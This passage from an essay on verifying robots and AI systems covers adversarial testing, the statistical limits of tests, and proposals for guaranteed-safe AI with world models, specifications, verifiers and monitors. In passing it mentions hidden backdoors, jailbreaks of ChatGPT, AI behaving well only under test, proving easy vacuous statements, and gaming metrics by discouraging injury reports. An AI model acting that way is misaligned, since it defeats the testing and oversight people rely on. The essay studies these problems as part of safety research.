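The defences worked well against fixed attacks and made new attacks harder to develop. More search also helped. The program from the second row lost 90% of its games to the new adversary, but only 42% when it searched far more per move. None of the defences stopped an opponent that could adapt.

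The walking robot may have resisted new attacks because its adversary controlled only a few quantities within narrow limits, whereas a Go player can steer the game into an enormous number of positions. The new attacks on the robot may also have been too weak. Tseng and colleagues found that some intermediate versions of their Go program looked robust only because the adversary trained against them had become stuck in poor strategies, and a later adversary beat every version. A failed attack is therefore much weaker evidence about a policy than a successful one.

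Robots may also face human attackers who tamper with their sensors and commands. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), a humanoid robot reached its goal in all 16 runs without an attack, but attacks disrupted 30 of 40 runs when it had no defence. When attackers and defenders adapted to each other, the robot reached its goal in only 25 of 120 runs.

### What a clean record proves

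Suppose a robot fails independently in each trial with probability p. The chance of N trials without a failure is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N.

If a controller completes N independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/N when N is large. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded.

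| Record | Trials without failure | 95% upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Racing drone after the accelerometer repair | 3 | 63% |
| Walking robot on flat ground | 5 | 45% |
| X-15-3 before its fatal flight | 64 | 4.6% |
| Walking robot under random pushes | 1,000 | 0.3% |

Testing is enough for modest targets. To show that a warehouse robot falls less than once in 1,000 hours, its maker needs about 3,000 hours without a fall, which ten robots running day and night can log in under two weeks. To show fewer than one failure in a billion hours, the maker would need three billion hours without a failure. That would take one machine about 342,000 years, or 10,000 machines about 34 years.

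Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), using the example of a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before its first failure. Even if engineers tested 10,000 copies at once, they would expect to wait 114 years to see a failure.

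Butler and Finelli then considered ways around the problem. One is to fix each fault as it is found and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. For six programs from an earlier experiment, Butler and Finelli calculated that finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Another is to let several separately written programs vote. The calculated failure rate is very low if the programs fail independently, but the programs in a 27-program experiment failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Proving that such joint failures are rare enough would again take impossibly long tests.

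They allowed one exception, for systems that act rarely and that engineers can test much faster than real time. A robot simulator running 100,000 times faster than reality could accumulate three billion hours of testing in under four years, but the resulting bound would apply to the simulated robot. The racing drones' real crash rates differed from their simulated ones.

Later writers on software safety broadly agree. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that scientific grounds support only relatively modest claims of reliability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises that demonstrating extremely high reliability this way is difficult. This does not automatically favour proofs, because, as Butler and Finelli point out, experiments also cannot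 show whether formal verification produces more reliable software at such high levels.

The 3/N bound also assumes that future use resembles the tests. If a robot gets a new floor, a heavier load or a retrained policy, its old trials no longer give a valid bound. Similarly, the X-15-3's last flight carried equipment that had never flown so high. An adversary also changes the conditions, by deliberately choosing the situations in which the policy does worst. That is how the walking policy could have a fall rate below 0.3% under random pushes, at 95% confidence, and still fall in every trial with an adversary.

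### How accurate must a simulator be?

Ben Recht argues in *Reticulating Splines* (2026) that no one knows how accurate a robot's model needs to be. Many engineers believe that a simple model is good enough if the robot can react quickly and forcefully enough, but nobody can say in advance how quick and forceful the reactions must be. More detail does not always help. In a study of autonomous driving that Recht cites, a crude model of the car's motion did as well as a more accurate one. But two physical systems can behave almost identically without feedback and very differently with it, so the model has to be right in a few places that are hard to identify beforehand. *Discussion and Open Problems*, a page on the gap between simulation and reality, also treats whether accurate physics is necessary as an open question.

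Measuring the robot may not settle the matter, because its basic controllers usually stay on for safety. If the vessel always runs the policy u = −0.7x, every record shows the error halving at each step. Those records fit the true vessel, whose errors grow by a factor of 1.2 per step without control and whose heater has strength 1. They fit equally well a vessel whose errors shrink to 0.64 of their size per step without control and whose heater has strength 0.2. An engineer who believed the second description would choose u = −3.2x to remove the error in one step, but on the true vessel this policy would double the error at each step. Adding varied test signals would distinguish the two cases, so Recht's objection applies to records made without them.

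Domain randomisation uses many descriptions instead of one, but someone still has to choose the distribution they are drawn from. Recht questions what it would mean to sample a floor's coefficient of friction. In practice, he writes, developers try the robot, see what goes wrong, add it to the simulator and train again. In *At least it's an ethos?* he concludes that real robustness comes from engineering expertise and years of work in simulation and pilot programmes, more than from mathematical rigour.

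Both racing teams worked roughly this way. Swift's developers corrected their simulator with flight data, and the Abu Dhabi team repaired its position estimator after crashes. The method suits machines whose failures do little damage and happen often enough to learn from. As failures become rarer, testing takes longer to reveal the next fault, which is why Butler and Finelli's projected test times were so long. Recht makes a similar distinction in *Small World Models* (2026), doubting that most small robots need sophisticated robust control but making an exception for complex aerospace systems.

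### Errors that occur together

Robust control theorists have long warned about simulators. One of their objections, according to Recht, is that a policy can exploit quirks of the simulator that the real plant lacks. Bernat and colleagues saw this when they designed controllers from estimated models of a plant that was very hard to control. When they had little data, the controllers that looked best on the estimated model performed worst on the real plant, and many were unstable.

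The other objection is that tests which vary one error at a time can miss a dangerous combination. Doyle introduced the structured singular value to address this problem. The vessel's policy with the lowest average cost, k = 0.89, remains stable when the heater is 1.5 times as strong as expected, and also when measurements arrive one step late. If both happen at once, the error oscillates and grows by about 16% per step. Analyzing both errors together shows that, with the delay, the heater's strength must stay below about 1.12 times its expected value. The policy with the lowest worst-case cost, k = 1.17, is unstable with the delay alone, because its uncertainty set did not include delay.

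Domain randomisation usually varies many parameters in the same run, but if it draws each one independently, it rarely produces several extreme values together. A failure that requires three parameters to be in the worst tenth of their ranges would appear in only one run in 1,000. On a real robot, one cause can shift all three. A weak battery, for example, could reduce the thrust of every motor and slow their response. An adversary can find such combinations without anyone listing them, as it did with the walking robot, but it can search only among the kinds of error that its designers let it use.

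## Guaranteed safe AI: proofs about powerful systems in the world

Butler and Finelli calculated that no feasible amount of testing can demonstrate the failure rates people expect of aircraft. Some researchers think that future AI systems will need to be at least that reliable, and that only proofs can provide this reliability. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out this position. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, and Clark Barrett, who co-developed the Reluplex verifier. The proposal covers systems from self-driving cars to AI more intelligent than people.

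They argue that testing cannot give enough confidence in such systems. Testers evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users bypassed its safety precautions within a day of its release. A developer can hide a backdoor in a network so well that testers are unlikely to find it without knowing the trigger. An AI that can recognise a test might behave well only during the test.

Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and once engineers understood bridges better, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade. Better materials may explain part of that drop. Bridge theory also relies on measured loads and strengths, so a similar theory of AI would need its own measurements.

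### A world model, a specification and a verifier

In the proposal, a *guaranteed safe* AI system comes with three things:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification in the world model. This can be a proof, or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

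The specification should reflect how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where it cannot be exact, it should err towards including too many possibilities.

The theorem about the chemical vessel has the same three parts. Its world model is the temperature equation with the stated limits on heater strength and disturbances, and its specification is the 2.5-degree limit. Anyone who checks the arithmetic can act as the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees of this form for household robots, machines that make DNA to order, and an AI that designs interventions to stabilise the climate.

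Without a world model, a verifier can only relate an AI's inputs to its outputs. The first ACAS Xu proofs did this for single advisories, so they could not rule out collisions. A world model lets the verifier check each output before it takes effect, much as a safety filter does, so the AI itself can remain an opaque neural network.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table shows the lowest level, one middle level and the highest level of each scale.

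| Part | Bottom | Middle | Top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | None; assumptions stay hidden in the training data | Level 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully checked | Level 5: none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification (0 to 7) | None | Level 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise | Level 7: everything people might want, in every situation |
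| Verifier (0 to 10) | No quantitative guarantee | Level 5: an automated search for failures that also examines the AI's internal states | Level 10: a proven limit on the chance of failure, with a proof that people can read |

Testing with domain randomisation is Level 3 on the verifier scale, and testing against an adversary like the one that toppled the walking robot is roughly Level 4. Dalrymple and colleagues require Level 8 or higher for a strong guarantee. At Level 8, the verifier can calculate how much of the range of possible situations it has covered. At Level 9, it proves an upper limit on the probability of failure.

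A high grade for one part cannot make up for a low grade in another. For example, a Level 9 proof about a Level 1 world model (a learned, unaudited simulator) would be strong, but the model may be wrong.

### Building up from physics

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the paper, had already proposed a more ambitious version in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They would derive world models from the laws of physics, proving that each simplified model correctly summarises a more detailed one, the way a description of a fluid summarises the motion of its molecules. They would also build hardware from simple sensors, memory chips and processors, each with a proof that it meets its specification and reveals any tampering. Proofs about larger machines could then rely on the proofs about their components.

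Tegmark and Omohundro would also replace neural networks, where possible, with conventional programs that are easier to verify. An AI could write these programs from scratch or extract them from what a network has learned. Dalrymple and colleagues list near-term goals for this work, such as AI chips that run only in a permitted place or until a fixed date, and DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

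These goals need far less than a model of the whole world. A synthesiser that refuses every sequence on a list needs no model of disease, because it only compares sequences. But it could still make a dangerous sequence that is not on the list, which would be a specification mismatch. To refuse every dangerous sequence, it would need a model of how molecules harm people. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect knowledge of physics would not provide such a model, since a molecule's toxicity depends on facts about human cells that scientists have to observe.

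### What proof has achieved in software

Supporters cite software as evidence that large proofs can work in practice. A *compiler* translates the code programmers write into instructions for a processor, and a faulty one can introduce errors into a correct program. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that most of its translation steps preserve what the program does.

Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen and colleagues tested CompCert alongside other compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Their tool generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results, since a disagreement meant that at least one compiler was wrong. They found faults in every compiler they tried and reported more than 325 to the developers. In CompCert they found faults only outside the verified passes, even after about six years of processor time.

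This is unusually good evidence for the value of proof, because the same tests found errors in the corresponding parts of the other compilers. Ordinary development and testing had repeatedly missed those errors, and the proof appears to have prevented similar ones in CompCert. However, CompCert performs fewer optimisations than its main rivals, which gives it fewer opportunities for error, and random tests cannot establish that the verified passes have no faults.

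One of CompCert's errors resembled a model mismatch. CompCert's description of the processor left out a limit on the size of a number in one kind of instruction, so the compiler could produce instructions that the processor could not represent. The next tool in the chain caught the problem.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), by Pedro Fonseca, Kaiyuan Zhang and colleagues, looks for such gaps in distributed systems, which run on several computers that must cooperate even when messages go missing or machines crash. Fonseca and colleagues reviewed and tested three systems with machine-checked proofs and found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results to users.

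| Location of the fault | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the operating system, files and network | 11 |
| Specifications | 3 |
| Tools that carry out the verification | 2 |

Fonseca and colleagues found no errors in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers cooperate. As with CompCert, the proofs seem to have worked where they applied, and the remaining faults lay mostly at the boundaries of what the proofs covered. Developers can therefore direct their testing at those boundaries. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit for this that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

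Verified software has also withstood deliberate attacks. seL4 is a *microkernel*, the small core of an operating system that keeps applications separate. In a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, expert attackers tried to break into vehicles running seL4 and other verified components. Ammann says in *Safeguarded AI* that the components withstood the attacks, including on a helicopter that can carry a crew.

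Proofcraft (2026), a company that verifies software, announced in August that it had completed seL4's security proofs for AArch64, a widely used family of processors. The proofs show that, under listed assumptions, applications cannot read or change one another's information without permission. An attacker who takes over an unimportant application therefore can't use it to reach a critical one, but the proofs do not show that the critical application itself works correctly.

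Hardware can also invalidate such a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. For example, rapidly accessing one row of a memory chip can change data in neighbouring rows, and a proof that assumes ideal memory does not cover this.

A powerful AI in the open world would have many more such edges. The C language and a processor's instruction set are human inventions with written definitions, and engineers build the hardware to match. People, diseases and economies have no written definitions for a verifier to use.

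### When AI writes the proofs

The main practical obstacle used to be labour, since experts could need years to verify a modest program. AI has greatly reduced the work required. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of AI agents wrote in 11 days under one researcher's direction.

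People do not need to trust the agents that write such a proof, because a *proof checker* can verify it. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but the checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. Dalrymple and colleagues say this takes only a few hundred lines of human-written code. Similarly, in control theory, a Lyapunov function can be hard to find, but once an AI proposes one, a much simpler program may be able to check that it proves stability.

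Fermat's Last Theorem is an unusually favourable case, because its statement is short and nobody disputes what it means: for any whole number n above 2, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. A checker cannot establish whether a statement about a hospital or a power grid describes the real one, or whether it is the statement people wanted. For example, "This program never returns a wrong answer" is true of a program that never returns an answer, and an AI under pressure to produce a proof might choose such an easy statement.

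Ammann therefore expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the search for proofs. He wants tools that help people inspect both, for example by showing a surprising behaviour that the specification allows or identifying an unnoticed assumption. AI can help with this work, but people still have to judge whether a specification captures what they want, and only observation can show whether a world model matches reality.

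### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) committed £59 million to these ideas in a programme called Safeguarded AI, with Dalrymple as its first director. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) set out the aim of building a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits in a particular job, such as balancing an electricity grid. ARIA hoped that successful demonstrations would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind such gatekeepers.

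The programme has changed considerably since then. The table combines ARIA's announcements with figures from Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025) and the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

| Strand | Original plan | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 22 projects to define languages for world models, specifications and proofs | 15 active and 7 closed in August |
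| Software and interfaces | £14.2 million for an expected three to six teams | Continuing, with a wider scope |
| Machine learning | £18 million for one non-profit organisation | Cancelled, with the money moved to tools |
| Physical applications | Nine teams in a first phase, followed by a second | First-phase projects allowed to finish; second phase cancelled |
| Cybersecurity | No separate strand | Eight projects with £22 million |

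ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand because general-purpose AI was improving so quickly. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he had come to expect many of the necessary abilities to appear soon without special funding. He also thought it more likely than not that ARIA would reject every proposal for the £18 million. The 2024 paper had proposed training a specialised AI to write proofs, and general-purpose models now do much of that work.

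The move away from physical applications had a different cause. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan assumed that dangerous AI might not become openly available, and events proved this wrong. A gatekeeper offers little protection if people can use an equally powerful AI without one. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with software that is harder for AI-assisted attackers to break into.

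The new cybersecurity projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. In its call for proposals, ARIA (2026) argued that formal proofs can eliminate whole classes of software weakness. Attackers would still have other routes, but defenders could concentrate their resources on those.

Among physical applications, ARIA highlights a project on pharmaceutical supply chains. The project team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes and identified promising uses. It is now working with industrial partners to build and test products. This is useful groundwork, but not yet a working AI system with a proven guarantee. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

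Dalrymple's stated reasons for favouring software were urgency and faster feedback, and these changes do not show that modelling physical systems had failed. But the shift moves the programme towards problems where an adequate model is easiest to write, and leaves the harder part of the original proposal largely untested.

### Can anyone model people, biology and society?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that a proof gives a strong guarantee only about symbols, and that the AI threats people fear most involve systems too complex to model accurately. He argues that even a good model of the human body would be of limited use for proving safety without precise data on the particular bodies involved. He also doesn't expect AI to remove these obstacles in time.

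Researchers who want to combine learning with verification describe similar limits. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) observes that existing methods require an accurate model of everything relevant to safety, require complete knowledge of the environment's dynamics, or fail to scale to large problems.

Dalrymple and colleagues agree that an accurate and understandable model of human behaviour may be unattainable. They propose listing everything a person might do and proving safety for every case, rather than predicting what the person will do. This applies robust control's uncertainty set to people, and it has the same drawback. A car that allowed for every possible movement by every pedestrian could hardly drive down a busy street. Julian and Kochenderfer met a similar limit with highly manoeuvrable intruders. A practical set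 must therefore leave out some possible behaviour, and someone has to justify each omission.

Another reply is to include the model's unreliability in the guarantee. Suppose an AI provably meets its specification for n steps in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that the real system then meets the specification with probability at least

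(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Take one step per second and an error probability of one in a million.

| Time in operation | Steps | Guaranteed probability of safety |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 3,600 | 99.6% |
| One day | 86,400 | 91.7% |
| One year | 31.5 million | practically zero |

The calculation counts every modelling error as a disaster, so the true risk may be far lower. But guaranteeing a 99.9% chance of safety for a year in this way would require an ε of about 3 in 100 billion. By the 3/N rule, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 years of observation without a modelling error. Many machines could be observed in parallel to reach that total, but the evidence would count only if future conditions resembled past ones. The proof is therefore still subject to the limits of testing, because someone has to establish ε by observation.

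Conditions may change once an AI starts to use the model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warn that accurate predictions do not establish safety, partly because a planner tends to choose actions for which the model is too optimistic. A model could be right about 999 of 1,000 possible plans and still cause an accident if the planner picks the remaining one because its predicted result looks best. The simulated car's model made this kind of error when it predicted that the car would "teleport" out of a forbidden region.

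Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that accurate models of the relevant parts of the world are possible. This argument has some force, but people might not be able to read or check the AI's knowledge. A guarantee also has to cover everything the AI might do, while an attacker needs only one plan that works. And some dangerous systems may cause harm because they predict the world badly.

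Proponents' most general reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Regulators and outside experts can then challenge each one. This is an advantage over a vague assurance, although the assumptions may still be false.

### Can anyone define harm?

Engineers can write a useful specification for some machines. For example, they can require a car to avoid collisions even if they cannot define what counts as a pedestrian in every camera image. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend specifying the complete system in this way instead of each component.

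A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is much harder to formalise. Whether advice is harmful can depend on who follows it and what happens next, and people disagree about borderline cases. A narrower rule would forbid advice the AI believes to be harmful, but a verifier would then need a reliable way to tell what the AI believes.

A measurable substitute can also fail when an AI optimises it. Suppose a hospital AI must keep the number of reported injuries low. In ordinary use, fewer reports may mean fewer injuries, but the AI could also lower the number by discouraging reports. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that learning a specification from human behaviour does not solve the problem, because even unlimited data can be consistent with several sets of preferences.

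They answer that most other approaches to AI safety also need some formal description of what the AI should do. AI might help write better specifications, for example by finding cases where two proposed specifications disagree and asking people which result they prefer. Reluplex's counterexamples exposed a faulty ACAS Xu property in much the same way.

Narrow tasks are easier to specify. If an AI translates a program from C into Rust, a newer language that prevents many memory errors, the specification can require both programs to produce the same results. The old program defines most of the correct behaviour, but someone still has to decide whether an odd behaviour in it is a feature people rely on or a bug the translation should remove.

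Specifications also require people to decide how much risk to accept and whose preferences count when they conflict, because mathematics cannot settle these questions. Ammann's thesis includes research on how affected groups could make these decisions, and on how a regulator could confirm that a proof concerns the system actually in use.

### Do complexity results rule out verification?

Hasan (2026) argues in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* that verification has limits that no amount of computing power can remove. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) of a string of symbols x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a list of a million random coin flips almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the list can reproduce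 it.

Let x be a record of an AI's input, its output and the policy it should obey. Hasan proves that, for any fixed and sound system of proof, there is a size n beyond which the system cannot prove any statement of the form

"x complies with the policy, and K(x) is greater than n".

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the system could prove such a statement for some very large n. A short program could then search through all proofs, stop at the first proof of such a statement and print its x. The program needs only a fixed set of instructions and the digits of n, so for large n it is shorter than n. This means x has a complexity below n, which contradicts the statement.

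Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases of high complexity. This does not follow, because the obstacle applies to proving that a case is complex, not to proving that it complies. Suppose the policy limits a car to 50 km/h, and a case contains a million random sensor readings followed by a command to drive at 40 km/h. A simple checker can read the command and certify that it complies without proving that the readings are complex.

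Other theorems do limit verification. Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Katz and colleagues' NP-completeness result sets another limit. But a developer needs to certify only the system that will run, not every safe system. If the verifier fails on a design, the developer can simplify the design and try again.

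This answer also has a drawback, because the developer will have to reject some safe designs for lack of a proof, and these may include the most capable ones. Hasan recommends that each output carry its own certificate of compliance, which is close to what Dalrymple and colleagues propose.

### Noticing that the model is wrong

Since no world model will be perfect, supporters also want to check it while the AI operates. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a monitor that compares observations with the model's predictions and disables the AI when they diverge. Switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous, so such a system also needs a backup controller that can bring it to a safe state. The backup's guarantee has to rest on weaker assumptions, or the same modelling error could invalidate both guarantees.

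Delgrange gives the example of a warehouse robot that learns its way around by using the main corridor. Its model predicts that a rarely used shortcut is safe, but the robot has never seen the forklifts that drive there. A verifier that tracked where the model had enough data would mark the shortcut as uncertified and keep the robot out until it had learned more. Delgrange presents this as a research agenda, and the existing theory he hopes to extend works mainly on small problems with data collected in advance.

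Monitoring works best when errors become visible before they do harm and the system has a safe state to return to. A car, for example, can often slow down and stop. If an AI releases a pathogen or damages an ecosystem, the first clear sign of a modelling error may come too late for any backup to help.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving an AI for a limited period and then verifying it again. Shorter periods make the proof easier and give people regular opportunities to correct the model. They do not reduce the total risk by themselves, because an AI with a 1% chance of failure each month has about an 11% chance of failing within a year.

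They recommend using proofs alongside tests and other safeguards, and expect partial successes such as verified sensors and remote shutdown switches to be useful even if the larger project fails. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), whose lead authors include Bengio, Russell and Tegmark, similarly favours several layers of protection. It treats strong guarantees for general-purpose AI as a goal for research, because current methods cannot provide them.
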